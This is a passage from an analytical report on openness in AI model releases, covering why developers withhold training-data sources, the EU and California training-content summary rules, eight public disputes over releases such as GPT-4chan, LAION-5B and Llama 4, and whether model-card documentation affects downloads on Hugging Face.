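Developers might also withhold their sources because a list would help outsiders look for contamination, which happens when test questions end up in the training data and inflate a model's scores. None of the 41 releases met the contamination indicator, but that is weak evidence that developers are hiding it, since the indicator requires figures for every capability test and even models with public data failed it. Meta published figures on how much some important tests overlapped with Llama 3.1's training data. If contamination had been its main worry, it would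 more likely have withheld those figures and named the sources.

The effort of documenting training data is the least convincing explanation for not disclosing it, since small research groups disclose more than rich companies do. At most, it may explain an occasional omission, such as a missing statement that the data had not changed.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests two more reasons why companies had not published the training-content summary the EU requires. They may have been waiting for someone else to go first, or been reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same public material. That admission would embarrass a company that presents its data as an advantage, but it would hardly reveal a trade secret.

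People in the field think lawsuits discourage disclosure. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that made the Pile, wrote in June 2025 that researchers at some companies had said lawsuits kept them from publishing work on data. This account is second-hand, and EleutherAI has a stake in the matter. Blankvoort and colleagues attribute the growing secrecy to both competition and a wish to avoid liability.

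Several tests could separate these two motives:

- **Risky and safe sources.** A developer afraid of suits should name Wikipedia and be vague about books. One that is protecting its recipe should be vague about both, and especially about their shares.
- **Licensed data.** If legal risk is the main reason, developers that have paid for all their data should disclose much more than others. Rivals could still learn from the list, so competition predicts a smaller difference.
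- **Court rulings.** A ruling that clearly favours developers should lead to more named sources in the next releases if they fear suits, and should make little difference if they fear rivals.
- **Old models.** A recipe loses commercial value within a few years, so a developer that fears only rivals should eventually be willing to publish it.

The audit is a rough version of the last test. In August 2026, three years after Llama 2's release, Meta still had not disclosed enough about how it acquired the training data. Rivals would learn little from a list of that data now, so the result favours the legal explanation, although companies seldom update the documentation of old models for any reason.

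On this evidence, legal risk is probably an important reason developers don't name their sources, particularly for books, while competition better explains why they disclose less about computing power and processing. The case for the legal motive relies heavily on Meta, whose internal discussions became public only because of a lawsuit.

### Does silence protect the developer?

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents in a process called discovery. The authors who sued Anthropic initially focused on its use of the Pile. Discovery then showed that the company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and those downloads led to the $1.5 billion settlement. Meta planned to keep quiet about its use of LibGen, but discovery revealed that too.

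But plaintiffs need a plausible claim to reach discovery, so developers who don't name their training data are less likely to be sued. Their silence doesn't reduce the damages if they lose, and may increase them, because evidence of concealment can help to show that an infringement was wilful, which raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work.

A developer that names its sources can still win in court. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the claim that it had infringed 13 authors' copyrights by training on their books. He stressed that the ruling covered only those authors, who had argued their case badly, and he left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them. Meta's disclosure that it had used Books3 led to an expensive lawsuit, but under that ruling Meta owed nothing for the training itself.

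In Europe, good records can help a developer defend itself against a copyright suit. EU law lets companies mine works to which they have lawful access, unless the owner has reserved the right, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. A developer that relies on this rule has a much stronger defence if it can show which notices its crawler looked for, when it looked, and what it removed. Such records are less useful in the United States, where fair use does not depend on opt-outs, though they may help a developer show that it acted in good faith. They do not help a developer that took its books from a pirate library.

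### What the EU training-content summary asks for

The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, even for free and open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain, which determines whether a copyright owner would learn anything from it.

| Section | What the developer publishes | What it can leave out |
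|---|---|---|
| General information | The developer, the model and any parent model, the types of data, and a broad size range for each | The exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest | The names of smaller datasets |
| Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rights holders, and the names of other private datasets if these are publicly known | The names of licensors and of datasets that are not publicly known |
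| Scraped data | The crawlers and how they behaved, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and individual pages or works |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated the data, and some information about any others | How much it used |
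| Other sources | A description, for example of material the developer scanned itself | Individual titles |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | The details of its internal methods |

The size ranges are very broad. For text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Small companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

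The European Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders already know about its use from their contracts. It asks for more about public datasets and scraped pages, whose owners may not know their data was used. Most of the disclosure therefore covers the data most likely to be disputed. But a public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, and a dispute can be about a smaller one.

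Llama 1 came out before the rule applied, but it makes a good test case. Its paper reported 85 gigabytes of books in about 4.7 terabytes of data, or 1.8%. (Books made up 4.5% of the training because Meta ran the model through them more than twice.) If all seven sources count as public datasets, only Common Crawl, C4 and GitHub exceed the 3% limit. Meta could have filled in the template correctly without naming Books3, and writers whose books were used would have learned less from it than they did from the paper.

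Authors can't use the summary to find out whether a developer trained on a particular book, and the AI Office will not check individual works either. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell copyright owners, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* concludes that the template will do more for licensing deals with large publishers than for individual authors. It also notes that developers don't have to disclose how they filtered out works whose owners had opted out.

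### How well developers have filled it in

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), researchers in Dublin and at Mozilla, graded the five summaries they could find in January 2026. They turned the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gave a contact address, and gave more weight to the more important ones. They scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. The "transparency" grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the "usefulness" grade reflects whether readers can find and understand it.

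| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93%, A | 97%, A+ |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash, Poland) | 88%, B+ | 71%, C+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87%, B+ | 95%, A |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83%, B+ | 86%, B+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33%, D | 25%, F |

Only Microsoft's Phi failed. Microsoft left whole sections out of its document and answered a question about public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Microsoft had not labelled the document as the legal summary, and the researchers graded it because it looked like one. Phi-4 also dates from December 2024, so its summary isn't due until August 2027. The F therefore shows that the document would be inadequate as the legal summary, not that Microsoft had broken the law.

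Bria's high grade should also be read with care, because the company trained only on licensed data. The template requires very little information about such data, so Bria could get full marks without naming a single supplier. The template is therefore a poor test of whether licensing leads to openness.

Many more summaries have been published since January. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August, days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The group's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80. It also lists 46 models for which the group believes a summary is due but could not find one. Many companies that had published nothing in January evidently could produce a summary once they faced a fine, which fits Open Future's suggestion that they were waiting.

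Most of the new summaries from large companies are mediocre. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ on both counts, and Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer got a C and a D+, the same as several of Anthropic's closed models. Summaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss and several of IBM's Granite models are listed as missing. IBM came top of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a missing summary doesn't always mean a company is secretive. The top grades went mainly to small open developers such as the French start-up Pleias.

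### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI, free or paid, that has been released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and is offered to Californians. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for revenue or computing power. Substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes a model's performance, so the law may apply to people whose changes to open models would fall far below the EU's threshold.

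The developer must post a "high-level summary" on its website that gives the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether it bought or licensed them. The summary must also state whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The question about copyright is more direct than anything in the EU template. A developer that answers yes has not admitted infringement, since it may have a licence or a fair use defence, but a plaintiff would quote the answer.

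California provides no template, and its law doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably have to go through the state's general unfair competition law. A developer that fears copyright suits may well decide that a vague summary is safer.

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court in late December 2025, arguing that it unconstitutionally forces the company to give away trade secrets and compels its speech. A judge declined to block the law while the case continued. At least one developer is therefore willing to defend secrecy about its data openly on competitive grounds, though a company that feared copyright suits would also have reason to make that argument.

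### Who can afford to publish everything?

The safest way to be open about training data is to train only on material that anyone may use. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, then about two years old. Such text can therefore produce a usable model, but nobody has yet shown that it can produce one that competes with the best.

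Other developers are open about data that they did not license. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models. Most of that data comes from Common Crawl and includes web pages whose authors never agreed to have them used for training. OLMo 3 scored 17 in the audit, one point below the highest score.

The Apertus team tries to reduce the legal risk of training on web data. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team lists every training dataset with its exact version and licence, and that all of the datasets can be downloaded. The first version's training text amounted to 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The team removed personal information and trained the model in a way that makes it less likely to repeat text word for word. It also applied opt-outs retroactively,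 removing pages collected before a website's owner refused crawlers.

Xu and colleagues describe the first version's sources as permissively licensed. They presumably mean the datasets rather than every page in them, since website owners who had already granted a licence would have no need to opt out. The European Commission's template likewise warns that a dataset that is free to download can still contain protected works.

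So openness about data does not require a fully licensed corpus. But the developers who publish everything are mostly universities, non-profits and small companies, and plaintiffs gain little by suing someone who can't pay. EleutherAI's history suggests that copyright law matters even to these developers. Three of the reproducible releases in the audit, including the top scorer, Cerebras-GPT, were trained on a version of the Pile that included Books3, and their developers disclosed this. All three came out before the suit against Meta.

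Openness may also reduce model quality. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. Smaller budgets probably explain some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much comes from leaving out restricted data.

Nvidia is the best evidence that a rich company can disclose more. Authors sued it over Books3 in 2024, yet the AI Accountability Lab gives Nvidia's newest Nemotron models a B for transparency, a higher grade than it gives any model from Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. Nvidia has also published large parts of its pretraining data.

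A company with much to lose probably can't risk naming a pirate library as a source, but it can avoid using one. Books were under 2% of Llama 1's data by size. Meta evidently valued them more than that figure suggests, since it trained on them more than twice, and buying replacements would cost money. Avoiding pirated books would still leave disputes over the web pages that made up most of the data, but there a developer could at least point to its record of honouring opt-outs.

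## What happens when the public turns against a release?

Meta's employees worried about the press as well as the courts when they discussed hiding their use of LibGen. Eight well-known disputes, six over models and two over datasets, give some idea of what public criticism achieves. The points to compare are what the developer released, who objected and why, how long the developer took to respond, what changed, and whether people could still get copies afterwards.

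### Datasets made from other people's pictures and posts

LAION-5B was a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, offered it for research, and companies used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset contained links to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel, who wrote the underlying study, counted 1,008 suspect links that still worked. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day Stanford published the findings, and asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the links.

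LAION (2024) says it then cleaned the dataset without opening the suspect images, because opening them might have been illegal. Two child-protection organisations, in Britain and Canada, supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse material. LAION compared these, and others from Thiel, with the hashes of its own entries and removed 2,236 matching links, many of which were probably dead. LAION released the new version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Anyone with a copy of the old dataset could compare it with the new one to find what to delete.

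The other dataset came from the social network Bluesky. On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a million public posts, with who wrote them and when. Hundreds of people complained that he had not asked their permission. He removed the posts and apologised by the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024).

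Other people then collected far more posts from Bluesky's public feed and put them on the same hub. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* found collections of 2 million, 8 million and 298 million posts, and at least six similar ones. The person behind the largest used a pseudonym and advised people not to post if they didn't want to be recorded. The outrage seems to have provoked some of the new collectors.

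### Models criticised for what they produced

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an existing open model on posts from a 4chan message board known for racism and antisemitism. He then used the model to run bots that posed as people on that board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient (2022). On 3 June 2022 he published a video about the experiment and put the model on Hugging Face. The same day, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected that Hugging Face was hosting a model designed to produce harmful content. Other researchers thought it unethical to experiment on people who didn't know they were talking to a bot.

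Hugging Face first decided to keep the model but disabled the tool for trying it in a browser. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained in a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database that the model card and the video had warned clearly about the model's problems. Fortune (2022) reported that by 7 June the company had hurriedly added a "gate" that restricted who could download the model. Soon afterwards it disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

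Meta's Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers and other texts, met a similar reaction in November 2022. It produced plausible nonsense, and Vice reported that it generated citations that named real authors but linked to papers that did not exist. Meta closed the public demo after three days. It left the model on the software site GitHub, where anyone could download all five versions, according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*.

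The dispute may have had more effect on Meta's next release. In February 2023 researchers had to fill in a form to get the first Llama model. Asked why, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, replied that when the company had made Galactica available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". He said this in an argument, but his colleague Joelle Pineau also told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had applied the lessons of Galactica to its next models. But someone leaked Llama's weights about a week after the release, and in July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

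The response to Stable Diffusion 1.5 took much longer. Stanford's December 2023 report had identified this lightly filtered image generator as the most popular model for making explicit images. The model stayed on its original Hugging Face page until 29 August 2024, when the American company Runway removed it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained.

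That may be true, but the timing makes it hard to believe that criticism played no part. Other events that week could also have influenced Runway. French authorities charged the head of the messaging app Telegram, partly over abuse material on the app, and LAION was about to release its cleaned dataset.

### Arguments over secrecy, scores and missing tests

Critics of the GPT-2 release wanted more openness. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalls that many machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its work harder to check. People in AI policy mostly approved of OpenAI's decision.

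OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. It also published a model card and a report on its approach, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI wrote in its final release announcement that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Survey respondents had also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10).

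OpenAI presented the November release as the last step of its original plan, so it did not concede that the critics had changed anything. But by CSET's account, OpenAI announced the staged release in May, three months after the objections began, and the criticism may have influenced the plan. Other researchers had also partly or fully reproduced the model by then, which made withholding it less useful.

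In April 2025 there was a dispute over a test score for Maverick, one of Meta's Llama 4 models. Maverick had done very well on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered a version customised to please human judges, which differed from the one people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) on 8 April. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, tightened its rules and tested the downloadable model. It ranked about 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

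Meta said in its defence that it experiments with many versions. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that the company had labelled its entry "experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid a customised model. Open weights helped settle the matter, because LMArena could test exactly the model people were downloading.

The longer-term harm seems to have been to people inside Meta. In January 2026 LeCun, who was leaving to start his own company, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit". He also said, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, that Mark Zuckerberg had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun was on poor terms with Meta by then, so his account may not be neutral.

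DeepSeek faced milder criticism when it released V3.2 in December 2025. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, complained that the company's documentation mentioned no safety tests before release. The article accepted that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them, and said the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. DeepSeek seems to have changed nothing in response, although Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company adopted a policy on risky open releases a year later.

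The omission was also normal for Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports the finding in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026).

### The eight disputes side by side

| Release | Who objected, and why | Time to a response | What changed | Copies afterwards |
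|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Researchers, because OpenAI withheld the full model | 3 months to a staged plan, 9 to the full model | Staged release, a report and a model card | Available, as the critics wanted |
| GPT-4chan (2022) | Researchers, over hate speech and bots posing as people | 4 days or less | Hugging Face restricted access, then disabled it | Available elsewhere |
| Galactica (2022) | Scientists, over false and offensive text | 3 days | Meta closed the demo | Available from Meta |
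| LAION-5B (2023) | Stanford researchers, over links to child abuse images | Same day | Withdrawal, then a cleaned version after 8 months | Old copies in private hands |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2024) | Researchers, over sexual images of children | 8 months after Stanford's report, days after a direct question | Runway removed the model's page | Available elsewhere |
| Bluesky posts (2024) | The people who wrote them, over consent | About 1 day | Withdrawal and an apology | Larger collections appeared |
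| Llama 4 (2025) | Users and LMArena, over a misleading score | About a week at most | An explanation from Meta, and new leaderboard rules | Available from Meta |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | A newsletter, over missing safety tests | None apparent | Nothing apparent | Available from DeepSeek |

### Which objections brought a withdrawal?

Someone withdrew the files in four of the eight cases: GPT-4chan, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the two datasets. In all four, critics objected to material that abused, insulted or exposed real people. Complaints about secrecy, errors and misleading scores led to new documents, explanations, a closed demo and stricter leaderboard rules. Only one of the eight complaints was directly about risk disclosure. It concerned missing safety tests and apparently had no effect.

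One likely reason is that a missing test gives people nothing to look at. Anyone can understand a hateful post or find their own name in a dataset. To be angry about V3.2, a person has to know what a safety test is and why a developer should publish one, and also care about a danger that even the critics thought unlikely for this model.

Fear of the law may explain some of the withdrawals better than shame. Child abuse images are illegal to possess in many countries, and LAION acknowledged in its first notice that its dataset might lead to illegal content. Runway took down its model in the same week that the Telegram case showed technology executives could face charges. Some Bluesky users argued that the datasets broke European data protection law, though a lawyer told 404 Media that the question was not straightforward. Only GPT-4chan came down without an obvious legal threat, and Hugging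 Face took it down while the developer was still defending the release.

In all four cases, copies of the material remained after the original page came down. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulated widely, more than a year after Runway took it down. LAION achieved more because it also published a replacement, which gave researchers a reason to switch to the clean version and gave those with old copies a way to repair them. After Runway's removal, people who wanted the same model only had to find another copy.

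### Do brands, hosting pages and victims matter?

Judging by the table alone, the presence of identifiable victims seems to determine whether a release is withdrawn. All four releases with an obvious group of injured people were withdrawn, and none of the other four were. If four of the eight releases had been withdrawn at random, the probability of this exact split would be 1 in 70.

However, the developer's fame divides the cases in exactly the same way. The four releases that stayed up came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, while the four that came down were from a YouTuber, a librarian, a non-profit and a start-up. It's also easy to find a pattern in eight cases after seeing how they ended, so the 1 in 70 figure is weak evidence.

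Critics of GPT-4chan did not have to identify an individual victim, because people could easily imagine who would be hurt. Kilcher repeatedly asked the critics for a concrete instance of harm, or at least a likely one that people couldn't already cause with older models, but Hugging Face disabled the model anyway.

Well-known developers seem more likely to respond to public criticism, but no more likely to withdraw a release. Meta reacted to the outcry over Galactica within three days, but it took down only the demo, which was the most visible embarrassment and easy to close. Withdrawing Llama 4, its flagship model, would have been a much greater loss. None of the four withdrawn releases was as important to its developer, and Runway described its model as unmaintained.

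When a model has a single hosting page, critics know whom to address and one company can withdraw it. Withdrawal is still unlikely unless whoever controls the page cares what the critics think. Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were also on Hugging Face, and neither was withdrawn. Delangue showed that he cared when he wrote publicly that Kilcher's experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate".

The critics may also disagree with each other, or matter less to the developer than its admirers do. Researchers punished OpenAI for caution that policy experts praised. Kilcher's video about GPT-4chan drew 143,000 views and became the fifth most popular on his channel, and his viewers mostly liked it. Bovens's doubt about social accountability, that the forum is often too vague to judge anyone, applies here because a developer can listen to whichever part of the public approves of it.

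Public backlash sometimes prompts a platform to build a tool that later releases also use. Hugging Face hurried to build gated access because of GPT-4chan. Two years later, LAION used gated access on the same hub for its cleaned dataset, and asked applicants to state their affiliation and accept that the data might contain disturbing content.

### What a list of famous cases leaves out

We know about these disputes because the press covered them, and the press is more likely to cover a withdrawal than an ignored complaint. Suppose critics attack 100 releases in a year and developers withdraw four. If the press reports all four withdrawals but only four of the other 96 disputes, a list drawn from press reports will show a success rate of 50% instead of the true rate of 4%.

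The list also misses releases that developers abandon before anyone hears of them. Connor Leahy's version of GPT-2 was nearly one of these. In 2019 Leahy, an independent researcher, reproduced the model and announced on Twitter that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI. CSET reports that he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. If he had talked to them before announcing his plan, nobody would count the case as a success for criticism, although criticism achieved more here than in any of the eight listed cases because no copies got out.

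A fairer sample would start with releases instead of disputes. Researchers could take every model above a certain number of downloads in one year, record the criticism each received within a month, and check six months later whether the files, licence or documentation had changed. They would still miss decisions made in private, but would count the complaints that developers ignored.

### Does outrage punish the wrong people?

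A serious objection to relying on backlash is that it punishes candid developers. Stanford's researchers could search LAION-5B because LAION had published it. LAION points out that the makers of closed image generators, and of many open-weight models, don't reveal their data, so nobody can examine it in the same way. Meta similarly exposed itself to criticism by naming Books3 as a data source. Kilcher had also written in his model card that the model was very likely to produce offensive text, and had contacted Hugging Face before the release.

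Public outrage swayed van Strien, the person already most inclined to listen. He used his own name, answered his critics and deleted the data. The pseudonymous collector, who had 298 times as many posts and no job or reputation at stake, mocked the people who complained.

A hub could correct some of this imbalance, since it can remove anonymous uploads as easily as signed ones. So far, removal seems patchy. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) reported that the hub had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while plenty of others remained. It is unclear whether public criticism prompted that removal. The hub hosts thousands of "abliterated" models, so critics can hardly campaign against each one.

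Candour did have some rewards. When Hugging Face initially kept Kilcher's model up, it cited his frank warnings as a reason. LAION's openness let other organisations help with the repair, and Thiel, whose report had forced the withdrawal, later praised the improvements. A developer that publishes its mistakes may therefore suffer more at first but recover more easily. The comparison with DeepSeek is still discouraging, because a company that publishes a worrying test result gives its critics something to quote, while one that publishes no tests may receive no more criticism than a paragraph in a newsletter.

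Campaigns can also unfairly harm individuals. On 21 June 2022 Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of GPT-4chan, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it. Hugging Face had already disabled the model, so the statement could only damage Kilcher's standing and warn others. Dustin Tran, then at Google Brain, also opposed the unrestricted release, but thought a condemnation letter against a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*).

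Tran had a point about proportion, because a company's press office can handle a letter with hundreds of signatures, while an individual has to face it alone. But Kilcher had deliberately put bots among people who had not agreed to take part, and he had a large audience for his reply. Oakden-Rayner, a critic, received the worst treatment in the affair. After she spoke out, people sent her transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. Such abuse can discourage other researchers from raising problems.

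LAION says it was unfair that it learned of Stanford's findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, when the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or even months. If they had told LAION first, it could have taken the links down before news coverage drew attention to them. This is a good argument for warning developers privately when the material is dangerous and they can still remove it.

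Private warnings can also fail, as Mindgard found with Moonshot. A short deadline deals with both problems. The researcher tells the developer first, asks for a specific change, and publishes after a few days however the developer responds.

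## Do users, buyers, hubs and outside testers reward disclosure?

Very few releases cause a public dispute, so for most open models, the people who could reward a developer for good documentation are those who download the model, buy products built on it, host it or test it. Downloads are the easiest reward to measure because Hugging Face publishes a count for each model.

### Do better cards bring more downloads?

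*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The most downloaded models also had longer and fuller cards than the rest.

| | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 191 words | 521 words |
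| Has a training section | 74.3% | 81% |
| Has a limitations section | 17.4% | 39% |
| Has an evaluation section | 15.4% | 47% |
| Has an environmental impact section | 2.0% | 9% |

Users may prefer well-documented models. But a famous developer also has staff to write the model card and a name that attracts downloads whatever the card contains. The researchers ran an experiment to separate the effect of documentation from that of the developer's fame.

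In November 2022 one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after they added the cards. They made the same comparison for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone, to account for changes in downloads across the whole hub.

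They uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the larger first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so that batch shows no effect.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a fall in activity across the hub should have affected the comparison group too. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since a surge in one or two of the 16 models could have produced much of the 29%. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), the version published in *Nature Machine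 Intelligence*, no longer mentions the experiment in its abstract.

Even a reliable 29% would not show that users reward candour about risk. The researchers added whole cards, so people may have downloaded a model because they could now see what it was for. To measure the effect of a risk section, someone would have to repeat the experiment with two sets of new cards that differed only in that section.

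### Popular cards are longer, but not necessarily franker

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent study, compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the bottom 80%. When popularity is measured by downloads, the median model card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular one. But the groups overlap, and a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one only about 65% of the time.

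Popular cards also had more code examples and more links to research papers and to code on GitHub, all of which help someone get a model running. Wu and colleagues searched 18 popular cards by keyword and found something on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12, while 17 had a code example. They did not measure risk sections across the whole sample.

These findings and the study of 500 cards by Chae and colleagues, in which popularity did not predict documentation, can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Chae and colleagues counted words related to safety, while Wu and colleagues measured length, code and links, and a developer can make a card longer without saying more about risk.

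The studies also covered different sets of models. Chae and colleagues looked only at the top 500, nearly all of which have a card of some kind. Much of the contrast that Liang and colleagues found is between those models and a vast number of obscure ones with little or no documentation. A decent card may help to distinguish a serious release from an abandoned experiment, but a better card makes no visible difference among serious releases.

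In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) studied the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked 39 elements of each model's card. Models with fuller documentation tended to be more popular, but 96% of the cards had nothing on bias, risks and limitations, so the fuller cards rarely included warnings.

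The same study casts doubt on how carefully people choose models. The researchers tested the models as downloaded and found only a weak correlation between popularity and performance, at most 0.27 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If downloads follow performance this loosely, they probably don't closely follow risk sections, which hardly any of these cards contain.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of choice. Wu and colleagues point out that download counts include automated requests from scripts and applications, so one programmer's decision can add thousands.

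### Why leaderboard winners write less about risk

*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 models ready to use on Hugging Face in June 2024. It found evaluation results for 15.9% and documentation of risks for only 2.2%. An earlier version, *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (2024), reports that 21.6% had a heading for risks, so developers had written nothing under about nine in ten of those headings. Some software tools create a model card from Hugging Face's template and fill the empty sections with text such as "More information needed". Such placeholder text may also inflate the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found for limitations.

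Chakraborti and colleagues based their main analysis on 7,092 models of known size with public training data. (The abstract gives the number as 7,902 and the earlier version as 7,903.) Models with evaluation results had about two and a half times the odds of having risk documentation as models without them. This makes sense, since a developer who has tested a model has something to report.

The pattern was different among the 789 models that had also competed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking of language models by their average score on six tests, including school science, mathematics and common sense. Of these models, 8.7% documented risks, and the better performers did so less often. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 53.4% lower odds of documenting risks. For a model with an 8.7% chance of documenting them, that would mean a drop to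 about 4%.

The size of this effect is uncertain because only about 69 of the 789 models documented risks, and the analysis adjusts for more than 20 other characteristics. The researchers also stress that the correlation does not show that competing makes developers careless. The sample probably leaves out most of the best-known companies' models, because those companies seldom publish their training data.

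Still, leaderboards are a plausible reason for the pattern. A leaderboard that ranks models by one number doesn't reward developers for writing about bias, so those trying to move up the ranking have reason to spend their time elsewhere. Chakraborti and colleagues recommend that leaderboards measure more than performance. An easy first step would be to add a column showing whether each developer had reported safety tests, although developers would soon learn to write only the minimum needed to fill it.

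In their larger sample, models with more likes were somewhat more likely to have risk documentation, which is mildly encouraging. But the number of applications people had built on a model had no detectable relationship with its risk documentation. This is disappointing, because someone who builds an application has more reason to worry about a model's faults than someone who clicks "like".

Users don't seem to punish restrictions either. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences without limits on use account for a declining share of Hugging Face downloads, and that licences with acceptable use policies have mostly replaced them. Hobbyists who want a model free of every restriction are evidently not typical downloaders. But many users probably wanted a particular model and accepted whatever licence came with it, so the shift doesn't mean that they value the policies.

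### What could a buyer demand?

A company buying software can refuse to sign the contract until it gets the documents it wants, but an open model may come without a contract. A hospital that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines has no seller to question. If it pays another company to host the model, that company may know no more about the training data than the hospital does. Buyers can therefore put direct pressure on an open developer mainly when the developer also sells hosting, support or a premium version.

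A large organisation can get round this by setting conditions for using a model rather than for buying one. A health service could forbid its hospitals to run any model that lacks a bill of materials, wherever they got the files. A developer that published none would then lose all those hospitals as users at once, without anyone having to negotiate.

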